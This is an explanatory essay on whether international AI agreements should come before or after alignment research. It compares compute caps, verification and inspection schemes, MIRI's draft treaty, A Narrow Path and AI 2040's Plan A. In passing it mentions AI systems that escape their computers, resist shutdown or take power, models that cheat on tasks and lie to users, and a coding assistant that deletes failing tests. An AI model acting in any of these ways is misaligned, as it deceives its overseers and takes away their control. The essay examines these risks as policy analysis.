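# Should international stabilization come before or after technical AI safety progress?

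## The question and its terms

Plans for surviving advanced AI differ on which of two jobs should come first. The diplomatic job is to get rival states to limit the most dangerous AI development, and the scientific job is to learn how to build very capable AI that stays safe. Arms control negotiators have argued for about a century over a similar question, whether trust, inspection or cuts in weapons must come first.

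Suppose two rival states each have AI companies close to building systems far more capable than any human expert. The governments can negotiate limits now, before anyone knows how to make such a system safe or can prove how dangerous it would be. Or they can let the companies continue, fund a great deal of safety research, and negotiate later, when they know more. If they negotiate first, they may reach an agreement that neither side can check, or spend years in talks without reaching one. Waiting for research fails if the companies build these systems before researchers learn how to make them safe.

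### Terms

International stabilization means arrangements between states that keep any of them from racing to build dangerously capable AI or building it in secret. An example would be a treaty in which the United States and China both cap the size of new AI systems and let each other check compliance. Technical safety progress means research results that make AI systems more reliably safe, such as a test that detects deception in a system's reports about its own work.

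Most of the relevant safety research concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. A coding assistant told to make a failing program pass its tests is aligned, in a small way, if it fixes the program and misaligned if it deletes the tests. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A system that could run every laboratory in a large university better than the scientists there now would qualify.

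Compute means the chips and processing that companies use to train and run AI. Engineers often measure it in total operations, or FLOP. A hundred thousand chips, each running continuously at 10^15 operations a second, perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days, and a treaty could forbid training runs above a limit like that. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, regards compute as the most promising means of control for governments. A few firms make the advanced chips, and their data centres are large and use a lot of power.

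Verification is the process of judging whether another party to an agreement is keeping it. A state can do some of this from outside the other's territory, using satellites and seismometers, which arms controllers call national technical means. For example, a satellite might photograph an undeclared data centre under construction. On-site inspection requires the other side's consent because inspectors enter its territory or facilities, for instance to count chips.

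Confidence-building measures, such as a hotline between two capitals, reduce the fear of attack without cutting any arms. Advance notice of a very large training run might serve the same purpose for AI. Reductions cut, ban or halt the dangerous thing itself. In the 1987 INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The equivalent for AI is halting or capping development.

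### Why the order matters

One side of a deal usually has to move first, giving something up before the other does. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out how advocates of racing see the situation. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.) A state that races alone scores 4, and a state that holds back alone scores 0. If both hold back, each scores 3; if both race, each scores 2. Only the ranking of these scores matters, and it makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the advocates understate the danger, and cut the score for a mutual race to 1. That makes a deal worth more to both sides, but a state that stops first still scores 0 if its rival keeps racing.

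Carlsmith doubts that an AI race has to look like this. In Carlsmith's example, the risk of human extinction is 50 percent if a state builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if both hold back. If the rival is rushing, there is a strong case for rushing too. If the rival is holding back, the best choice depends on how bad a rival-led world would be. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a world led by one's own side 1, a rival-led world *r*, and the world after mutual restraint halfway between the last two. Rushing alone is then worth 0.5, and holding back is worth 0.9 × (1 + *r*)/2, which is more than 0.5 if *r* exceeds about 0.11. So a government will hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same, unless it finds a rival-led world hardly better than extinction, in which case it will rush regardless.

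Game theorists call this second situation a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but who will each chase a hare if they expect the other to leave. The difference between the two situations affects what should come first. In a stag hunt, reassurance may be enough to start cooperation, so a modest confidence-building measure can be effective. In a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance is not enough, and the parties need verification and some penalty for cheating from the outset. Carlsmith adds a worse possibility, in which a government does not believe in the danger at all and would rush whatever anyone else did. Neither reassurance nor inspection helps in that case until someone persuades the government that the danger is real.

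Some steps are also hard to reverse. A state can lift a pause on training within a day, but it cannot take back an algorithmic secret once a rival has learned it, and nobody can count on switching off a superintelligence that resists. This is a reason to take the reversible steps early, when the parties know least about each other.

Information also arrives over time, so waiting has some value. Carlsmith proposes that we start "building the brakes" now, by giving governments and companies the ability to restrain development, and that they use it if stronger evidence of danger turns up. But the opportunity for an agreement may pass in the meantime. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, warns that some developments in AI would make robust monitoring impossible. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier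 AI Research* (2026) gives the example of decentralized training, which spreads one training run over many sites. Inspectors looking for big data centres would find less, so a treaty might have to prohibit research into such methods.

As of late 2026 there may not be much time. METR, an outside evaluation organisation, found in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, with AI assistance responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR's estimate of the speedup runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone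 deliberately slows development. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, records that many sceptics remain, but arms control treaties have often taken longer than these forecasts allow.

### How agreement and safety research depend on each other

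Governments seldom give up an advantage unless they believe the danger is real and can check that others are keeping their promises. A deal may therefore need evidence of danger and working ways to verify compliance, both of which come largely from technical work. But safety research takes time, and when rivals are racing, a deal may be the only way to give researchers much time.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* expects other countries to join "once they understand AI risks better". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a hypothetical story in which states gain that understanding from a scare. They shut down and delete every copy of a dangerous AI system, take the episode as a warning of worse to come, and only then look for a way to slow down. There is no guarantee that a real scare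 would be serious enough to persuade governments yet small enough to contain. The evidence from real systems is more ambiguous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, so governments could cite the review either for or against slowing down.

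Verification has a similar gap, because chips are easier to track than ideas. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause might slow such research by limiting the chips available for experiments, but AI that does the research itself might speed it up. Either way, a cap on compute alone becomes less effective over time, and a hidden team of researchers in a rival state is much harder to find than a data centre. Secrecy limits even friendly inspection. Anthropic gave METR access and then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other AI developers. The stakes are higher between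 hostile states, since monitoring strong enough to reassure one side may expose the other to espionage or attack.

The need for time is easier to show. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a model of Carlsmith's to compare how capable an AI system a developer can handle safely with how capable a system it has built. Safety research raises the first level and ordinary AI research raises the second. The developer has to stop when the second is about to overtake the first, so tests for dangerous behaviour lose most of their value if nobody can act on a bad result. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers also have half as long with each generation of AI before the next replaces it, so they learn less from it.

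*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives rough estimates of how much time political action could provide. Strong international cooperation might allow ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled build-up of AI. A determined effort by the US government alone might allow one to three years, and a leading company using its own head start might have two to nine months. These are one researcher's guesses, but they differ so widely that even large errors would not change their ranking.

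The value of a delay, however, depends on what researchers do with it. Carlsmith weighs a delay against the deaths and other disasters that safe superintelligence might have prevented in the meantime, and concludes that it is worthwhile if each extra year cuts the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. That threshold seems easy to meet for the first few years. A halt during which nobody learns anything would not meet it, so an agreement depends on safety research for its value as well as for the evidence supporting it.

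Some people would break the circle by putting one side first. Some advocates of rapid development argue that alignment research depends on frontier systems, both as objects of study and as research assistants, so slowing AI would slow safety work too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take this seriously but answer that alignment would still leave other dangers, including deliberate misuse and a preventive war by the side that expects to lose. The forum post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a research-first plan meant to address such dangers, in which the first people with an aligned, superhuman AI declare a worldwide moratorium and use the AI to enforce it. Stabilization would then come second, imposed by whoever won the race. The 2025 treaty puts stabilization first, calling for a halt for as long as it takes to solve the critical alignment problems, on the grounds that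 the research is too immature to keep pace with AI development.

No one has to adopt either position, because evidence, verification and time all come in degrees. A little evidence may support a small deal, which may give researchers a year to find more evidence. How well this works depends on how the parties arrange the steps.

### Three ways to arrange the steps

Rigid sequencing means refusing to begin one step until another is complete. A government might refuse to discuss a cap on training until inspectors have counted every data centre, or a treaty might forbid all further training until alignment has a proven solution. Rigid sequencing protects the side that insists on it, and politicians can explain it easily at home. It also gives great power to anyone who can delay the first step.

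Step-for-step exchange splits a deal into small moves that each side makes in return for the other's. Suppose two states have each agreed to close 100 data centres. If one closes all of them first, it risks getting nothing in return for all 100. If they take turns closing five at a time, neither ever risks more than five. A state that cheats gains five closures but loses the rest of the deal, so cheating isn't worthwhile until the last few rounds, when little of the deal remains. The method therefore suits parties who expect to keep dealing with each other afterwards. It also requires concessions that can be divided into parts, as most secrets can't be.

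In parallel work, several steps proceed at once and none waits for another. For example, engineers test monitoring devices for chips while diplomats set up a hotline and alignment researchers continue their experiments. This is easy to begin because nobody gives up much by starting, but there is also little pressure to finish, so a government can let the talks stall while its companies keep building AI.

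The AI plans mix these patterns. Some put a halt first, while others start with a verified slowdown or domestic safety rules. Carlsmith doubts that a single pause followed by a return to the race is the right picture, and would prefer restraint that applies at each new level of capability, with standards for permission to continue. On that view, governments would face the question "before or after?" repeatedly, each time with somewhat better evidence.

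### Judging a demand about order

Failed negotiations are full of demands that something else happen first, but those demands may not be why the talks failed. A government that wants no agreement can hide this by asking first for something it knows the other side will refuse. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an essay on the theory and history of such talks, distinguishes three aims: disarmament, stability (limits on weapons that reward striking first) and advantage over a dangerous rival. The same demand can serve any of them. A government might demand "inspections first" to get reassurance, to look inside a rival's bases, or to keep a lead while the talks go nowhere. People can also sincerely believe that one thing must come before another. For example, the essay records an old objection to disarmament, that states arm because they have political quarrels and would have to settle those first.

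For each episode, it helps to ask who demanded which order, what happened when they kept to the demand or dropped it, and whether the demand caused the failure or merely expressed an unwillingness to agree. The best evidence on cause comes from moments when the demand changed. A state might refuse to discuss arms cuts until its rival allows inspections. If the rival allows them and the state signs, it meant what it said. If the state responds with a new condition instead, the old one was probably an excuse. If the state drops the demand and the talks succeed, the demand had been in the way, though a change of leader or a crisis in the same months could also explain the success.

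Private papers can settle some of this by showing what terms a government would have accepted. But these papers are often missing, and *The Purposes of Arms Control* notes the shortage of documents from the Soviet Union in particular, so some conclusions can only be probable. Governments are also divided. A foreign minister may want inspections for reassurance while a general supports them hoping the other side will refuse, which makes the demand both sincere and an excuse. The test is then whether dropping the demand would have persuaded enough of the government to sign.

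## A halt first: A Narrow Path and the MIRI draft treaty

Two groups have worked out in detail how governments could stop the development of superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on extinction risk from AI, published A Narrow Path in October 2024. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which once hoped to build an aligned AI before others built a dangerous one, published a draft agreement in November 2025. ControlAI's plan starts with national laws, while MIRI's starts with a deal between the United States and China.

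### A Narrow Path

In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, described *A Narrow Path* as a plan for humanity to survive superintelligence and then flourish. The plan has three phases, numbered from zero.

In Phase 0, called Safety, countries would immediately pass laws to stop anyone from developing AI that humans cannot control. The laws would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems or can escape from the computers they run on. Developers would have to show that a model's abilities stay within known bounds and get a licence for any model above a certain size. A national regulator could shut down a training run, prosecute the people responsible or, in an extreme case, dissolve the company and auction its assets. Phase 0 succeeds if nobody can build superintelligence for the next 20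 years.

Phase 1, Stability, adds international institutions, because the bans could collapse if rival governments fell out or somebody built a system in secret. It must produce a lasting system of oversight. The science needed to build transformative AI and keep control of it comes only after that, in Phase 2, Flourishing. It includes ways of measuring intelligence and engineering methods that make a system safe by design. The bans must hold for 20 years, and there is no guarantee that the science will be ready by then.

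National laws come first because a country can pass them without waiting for others. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*, a guide for campaigners, accepts that countries must eventually enforce international rules, but expects individual nations to adopt the measures at home first, then build consensus and pressure for a treaty. A government that already licenses large training runs has records and officials that foreign inspectors can later consult. ControlAI is particular about what the laws should cover, and Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation*, oppose a ban on new American data centres because it would not address the danger directly and would still allow companies to build dangerous AI.

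In this order, the first country to act gets no promise in return. A country with little AI industry can accept that, but its law restrains very few dangerous projects, while the United States would restrain many and give up much more. Phase 0 includes a treaty, but the plan doesn't set out how to deal with a government that breaks away until Phase 1, so the bans are weakest when they are new. The plan also relies on regulators independent of politicians, which China's political system lacks. China's nuclear regulators answer to the Communist Party but still work with international inspectors, so outside verification might make up for some of the missing independence.

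### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have the United States and China lead a coalition that other countries could join. The two governments would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, check training runs and update definitions day to day.

MIRI would rather limit what AI systems can do than how much computing goes into them, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The draft treaty therefore limits training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Anyone may train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP. Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP requires approval, and training with more than 10^24 is illegal. A lower limit of 10^23 applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement, since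 many of these are already public and no government can recall them.

Suppose a university laboratory owns 16 H100s, common AI chips made by NVIDIA. Together they cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, running efficiently, perform 10^22 operations in about a week. A company with 1,000 H100s could reach 10^24 in under twelve days.

| Training run | Hardware and time | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|---|
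| 9 × 10^21 FLOP | 16 H100s, 6.6 days | No report and no approval |
| 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100s, 8 days | Advance report, approval from both governments, monitoring |
| 9 × 10^23 FLOP | 1,000 H100s, 10.5 days | Advance report, approval from both governments, monitoring |
| 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 H100s, 13 days | Illegal without a special exemption |
| 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP on a model older than the agreement | 1,000 H100s, 31 hours | Illegal without a special exemption |

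The university could complete the 6.6-day run without telling anyone. For the 8-day run, it would have to submit its training code, open its data to supervised inspection and estimate the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors would check on site that the code used only methods on an approved list. Both governments would have to consent in writing, so either could block the run by doing nothing. During training, the technical body could ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if its abilities looked worrying. By contrast, under *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 30 days of silence from the inspecting agency counts as approval, unless the agency gives notice that it needs longer.

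The agreement bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, with exemptions for work such as safety evaluations and medical technology. It presumes that any unauthorised run over the limit is an attempt to build superintelligence, so a few extra days of training could expose a country to sanctions or worse. The limit is also low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, used about three times as much compute. According to MIRI's *Summary*, about 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as of 2025, beginning with GPT-4. People could keep running these models but could not train new ones at that scale.

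None of this works unless inspectors know where the chips are. Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and place it in a declared, monitored site. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. An appendix has a slower schedule, which starts on the first day with clusters of more than 10,000 chips, reaches those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, and leaves the smallest until the second year. The slower schedule is more believable because intelligence agencies can probably find a centre with 10,000 chips from its size, heat and power lines, but a cluster of fewer than 100 is hard to spot. Smugglers have also probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China already. New chips are easier to track, since TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, using lithography machines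 that only the Dutch firm ASML produces.

MIRI assumes about the same rate of algorithmic progress as the estimate Carlsmith cites, a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without telling the inspectors. The draft therefore restricts research on more efficient training, on training across many scattered sites and on better AI chips, but allows work on particular applications such as drug discovery. To enforce this, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations, and whistleblowers could claim asylum.

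MIRI considers this feasible because only about 5,000 researchers work at the top companies, and perhaps a few hundred of them are critical. It is still the weakest part of the scheme. MIRI acknowledges that a small group pursuing a new approach to AI might need only ordinary computers. An intelligence agency could easily miss such a group.

At declared sites, inspectors, cameras and power meters would monitor what the chips were doing. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could require cables that are fast enough to run models but too slow to train them. If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, they would have it switched off. MIRI estimates that secure remote monitoring is two to five years away, so the agreement would at first depend on having inspectors on site.

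Under the MIRI draft treaty, a government that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours. But the Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so as long as the council has only two members, either can veto an inspection of itself. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have allowed no veto over punishment for atomic violations, and *If Anyone Builds It* has a 15-seat council that approves inspections by majority. Under the MIRI draft, each government has to rely more on its own satellites and spies, and on the suspicion that a veto would arouse.

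Enforcement begins with trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, a country could sabotage a forbidden project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb the facility, and the other parties agree in advance not to retaliate. A country that wants to leave the treaty must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it remains a legitimate target if it then tries to build superintelligence. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either using force against the other's data centres. The threat of force is more credible against smaller states.

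The agreement has no end date. MIRI suggests that governments might lift the halt once alignment researchers have a record of success over several years and experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored development project, and they could add conditions about unemployment or concentration of power. Any amendment needs consensus in the council, so either founding government could keep the halt in place even if the other thought the problem was solved.

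### The case for stopping first

MIRI's argument for a halt first begins with the state of alignment research. Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers rather than writing in its goals, and nobody can read from those numbers what the system will try to do. Companies have worked hard to stop their models from cheating on tasks and lying to users, but have not fully succeeded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* treats these as easy versions of the problem and concludes that developers are not on track to solve the hard version in time.

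People who think ordinary engineering is making progress on alignment will reject that conclusion, but they may still have reason to support a halt. MIRI notes that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent, and that governments impose strict rules on the nuclear industry for risks hundreds of times less likely. To reject this argument, a sceptic would have to think that the danger is far below 10 percent, or that a halt would do great harm or be ineffective.

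Another argument for halting first is that people usually learn to manage a technology from its accidents, but they couldn't apply the lesson if an AI had permanently taken power from them. Nobody can say in advance which training run would produce such an AI, so MIRI wants to stop well before that point. MIRI also doubts that we can rely on AI systems to solve alignment. Early systems may not be capable enough, more capable ones are more dangerous, and researchers would have to trust work by systems that might themselves be misaligned.

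The argument about timing is more practical. Each year of delay puts more chips in more places and makes training cheaper, and governments may start building secret data centres that probably do not exist today. Once an AI can do serious AI research, inspectors have to control how people run it as well as how they train its successors, and running is much harder to monitor than training. In August 2025 MIRI judged that existing systems were not obviously capable enough for this to matter. That judgement is already dated, because METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI assistance. A treaty signed now would therefore probably need rules on what research existing models may do. MIRI was right that delay would make a halt harder, and its draft, which concentrates on training, may already be too weak.

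### Safety research without new models

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that alignment research depends on testing methods on capable models, seeing where the methods fail and improving them. Belrose believed that alignment research was mostly theory and achieved little before such models existed, and that a pause would bring back similar conditions.

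This objection was stronger in 2023, when GPT-4 was six months old, than it is now. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models exceeded MIRI's training limit, and researchers could still study them during a halt. They would have more time with each model than they do in a race, so the first few years of a halt could be unusually productive. The technical body could also exempt safety evaluations from the limits.

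It is less clear what researchers would do after that. MIRI expects the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that humans could not recover from a failure. Researchers cannot study those problems directly in older models, yet the halt might not end until experts agree the problems are solved. Officials would also have trouble separating safety research from the research they want to stop, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably usually makes it more useful too. A verified slowdown, as in AI 2040's Plan A, would keep giving researchers newer models to study, but at greater risk.

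A halt could end gradually through something like MIRI's monitored global project. Inspectors would let one group train a slightly more capable model, researchers would test their methods on it, and the group would continue only if the methods worked. Belrose's objection is therefore weak against a five-year halt but serious against one lasting several decades, which is the length MIRI thinks governments should prepare for.

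### Countries outside the agreement

Another objection is that a halt by cautious countries would hand the lead to reckless ones. MIRI agrees that this would happen if only the United States stopped. It estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pause by the United States and China, with no enforcement elsewhere, would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. MIRI also warns that a single successful project anywhere could be fatal. It lists other problems with a partial halt: firms in participating countries would face competitors with lower costs, researchers might move abroad, and a government that had signed could hide forbidden work in a country that had not.

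MIRI's draft treaty would prevent countries that stayed out from buying AI chips or the machines for making them, and the chips they already had would wear out or become obsolete. Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computing, and poorer ones would get help with the cost of monitoring. The ban on assisting forbidden research would still apply to people who went abroad, so a researcher who moved to a rogue laboratory would risk arrest. MIRI concedes that algorithmic progress in a country with few chips might eventually cancel the coalition's advantage, though it expects this to take many years.

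This works well for most of the world. Very few countries could build their own chip industry, and most countries with many advanced chips depend on trade with the United States or China. It works much less well for the two founders, whose cooperation makes the embargo possible. China is trying to replicate every stage of the supply chain, and the further it gets, the less it would lose by leaving. MIRI mentions stronger measures, such as switches that would let each government permanently disable the other's chip clusters, but leaves them out of the draft.

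The objection applies more strongly to A Narrow Path, because its first laws would bind a country before its rivals had promised anything. Keep the Future Human, another proposal for a halt, shows how a government might limit that risk. The United States would ask companies to stop any training run above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit, and encourage other countries to do the same, while indicating that it might lift the pause if they refused. It could lose some of its lead, but it would soon learn whether China was willing to follow.

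### The missing political will

MIRI concedes that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt, but argues that political will often appears suddenly. It suggests that a near miss, a popular movement or better-informed officials could prompt rapid action. These are all possible, but no one can plan when they will happen.

An appendix to the draft gives a more useful reply, a staged path that MIRI offers only as an illustration. In the first stage, the United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals, and begin tracking chips. In the second, they set up secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems and give notice of large training runs. In the third, they negotiate limits and test verification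 methods together. The halt takes effect only in the fourth stage, followed by a long period of alignment research and finally superintelligence.

On this path the halt comes before a solution to alignment but after a good deal of confidence-building and work on verification. MIRI says past arms control agreements developed similarly. But not all supporters of a halt would accept the wait. If Anyone Builds It advises against starting with smaller steps that let AI development continue, arguing that the situation is already out of control and may not become much clearer before it is too late.

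The disagreement is hard to settle because waiting might make governments more willing to sign but also give them more chips, better algorithms and more capable models to control. The 1991 START treaty, one of MIRI's precedents for declaring and inspecting dangerous equipment, followed nine years of intermittent negotiation. MIRI's report cited median forecasts of 2028 to 2033 for AI that automates AI research, but Lifland and colleagues expect it in 2027, according to their 2026 update. If the update is roughly right, the first three stages would have to take months, or the two governments would have to accept some limit on training while still building trust.

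## A verified slowdown first: AI 2040's Plan A

MIRI would halt AI development until alignment research catches up. In July 2026 another nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, proposed stopping only briefly, while governments learn to check on each other, followed by slow development under inspection. Its *AI 2040* is a fictional history of the years 2027 to 2040 in which this happens. The group calls this course Plan A and describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, a deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group assumes that the American government makes wise choices, but tries to have China and everyone else act as they really would.

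### The sequence

By 2029 in the story, the American president has decided that the AI race is out of control. If the United States slowed down alone, China would catch up, so the president proposes that both slow down together. China accepts because it has similar fears and because it is losing and would prefer an enforced tie. Neither government trusts the other, so the rest of the plan depends on inspection.

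Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explains the inspections in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments first take joint control of new chips, because otherwise any count of the world's chips would soon be out of date. They need the deal to do this, since some chip designers and factories are under US jurisdiction and others are under China's. The factories may then sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both sides check the deliveries.

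Next the governments locate the chips that already exist. Companies that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100s declare them first, according to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026). Within a year, every company with more than about 2,800 does the same. Analysts compare the declarations with sales records and satellite images. MIRI's draft covers holdings as small as 16 H100s, which are much harder to locate. But a company just under the 2,800 limit could finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the size at which MIRI's ban begins, in about four days.

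Once the governments know where the chips are, they can move them into data centres that both sides inspect. Alexander expects the monitoring equipment to take one to two years to prepare. Until then, all new training stops, but companies keep running their existing models. Plan A therefore starts with a halt, as MIRI's proposal does, but the halt ends once monitoring works rather than once alignment works.

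With monitoring in place, the two governments can set a ceiling on how capable AI systems may be and raise it in small steps, each permitting more only when the other does. This would be impossible if either could secretly train AI on a large scale. Existing companies still train the models and sell them around the world.

In 2035 the governments pause again, when AI systems match the best human experts in every field. They allowed AI to advance this far because they want these systems to do alignment research. Developers keep the systems in secured data centres under constant monitoring, since nobody has yet proved that they are aligned. Researchers first try to make the systems honest enough to trust with the work, then run enormous numbers of copies to research how to align superintelligence.

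In Plan A, superintelligence arrives in 2040 only because alignment research succeeds by then. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. The plan therefore requires alignment to be solved before superintelligence is built, although it doesn't order the earlier steps as strictly.

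### The missing chips

Alexander reports that inspectors could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. To see what the rest could do, suppose the world has 10 million H100s. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson gives the scenario's shares of computing power before the deal as 80 percent for the United States, 8 percent for China and 12 percent for everyone else, so China would own 800,000 of the chips. The table assumes that each hidden chip performs 10^15 operations a second and that one project controls them all.

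| What is hidden | Chips | Time to complete 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 percent of the world's chips | 150,000 | 8 days |
| 0.5 percent of the world's chips | 50,000 | 23 days |
| 1.5 percent of China's chips | 12,000 | 96 days |

The first row is close to a worst case, because many of the missing chips would be broken or in the hands of scattered smugglers. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* reports the team's median estimate of what a competent secret Chinese project could divert, which matches the second row. Any of these projects could train a substantial model. The same percentage also amounts to more hidden chips as the world's stock grows. The scenario's reporting threshold implies a world total of about 280 million H100-equivalents, of which 1.5 percent is 4.2 million.

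AI 2040 calculates that a hidden project with 1.5 percent of the compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That estimate depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. The declared chips outnumber the hidden ones by about 66 to 1. At the rate of algorithmic progress Carlsmith cites, it could take the hidden project about four years to match what the declared chips could do at the start. If regulators halved that rate, it would take eight.

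A secret project that matches an old frontier doesn't gain a decisive advantage, because the declared projects will have moved on and a small project has fewer chips for experiments. Still, the decade is safe only if governments slow algorithmic research a great deal. The AI Futures Project gives the secret project in its story less than a 10 percent chance of winning. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the risk higher, with around a 20 percent chance of a secret project overtaking the deal.

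### Why the slowdown has to end

AI 2040 rejects a fast race because safety researchers would have too little time. In Plan D, its scenario for such a race, AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence in about a year, while companies may spend as little as 1 percent of their resources on safety.

AI 2040 also rejects an open-ended halt, mainly because it expects any deal to decay. It estimates a roughly even chance that an international slowdown will collapse or seriously weaken within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 7 percent annually, and the deal would have an 18 percent chance of lasting 25 years and a 3 percent chance of lasting 50. Alexander cites as precedents New START, which expired in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two years. Assuming a constant risk may be too pessimistic, because governments can get used to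 inspections and come to rely on them. But the alignment research has to happen in the first decade, so the even odds of failure in that period matter even if the risk falls later.

A longer slowdown also helps anyone who cheats, because hidden projects keep working and an ordinary university's hardware might eventually be enough to train a dangerous system. No inspector could find every machine of that size. Alexander adds that other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, continue during a delay. A slowdown is therefore useful for only a limited time, which Plan A would use to get AI systems that can help with alignment.

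How governments use a slowdown matters as much as how long it lasts. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that a well-run ten-year Plan A has a 95 percent chance of leading to a great future. It puts the chance at 50 percent for a crude ten-year cap on compute with no exception for safety research, and at 20 percent for no slowdown. It also warns that a slowdown that comes too early or is badly run can do harm by using up political support and letting chips accumulate.

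### A long halt instead

AI 2040 calls an indefinite halt Plan S. Companies may keep running existing models, but governments forbid more capable ones and ban research into better algorithms. In the story, the halt covers 99 percent of the world's AI compute by the end of 2030. AI research becomes as disreputable among computer scientists as human cloning is among biologists, and progress is at least ten times slower than before.

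In discussing its announcement, the AI Futures Project says that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". Plan S is simpler, so inexpert regulators are less likely to botch it. The project still prefers Plan A because it expects a halt to collapse within a decade or so, after which the race would restart with less safety research done. Someone who thinks the deal will last, or that more capable systems won't help much with alignment, should prefer Plan S.

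One reader suggested making a halt last by destroying chip factories and the machines that equip them. Even if the deal then failed, governments would need perhaps 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry, and could negotiate again in the meantime. This answers the argument about decay well. Kokotajlo agreed it might be as good as Plan A, but said 100,000 hidden chips would matter much more in a world that had given up the rest. The suggestion also needs even more political will than Plan A, because a government would have to believe very strongly in the danger before it destroyed such a valuable industry.

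### If there is no deal

Plan B is a fallback if talks with China fail. Under it, the president merges the major American AI companies into one project and offers access to countries that cooperate. The United States sabotages China's AI programme to widen its lead, then uses that lead for safety research. The sabotage starts with cyberattacks and may extend to physical attacks.

Eli Lifland, a co-author, compared the plans in a supplement. Hamamoto gives Lifland's estimates and the range of odds that he and his co-authors assign to each plan happening.

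| Plan | From automated programming to AI that could seize control | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| D: race | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than the other plans in the table. Plan B gains some time but carries a high risk of war. By 2031 in the story, the president is under pressure either to hand control to AI systems or to escalate. AI 2040 also warns that the United States might carry out the sabotage and then not slow down.

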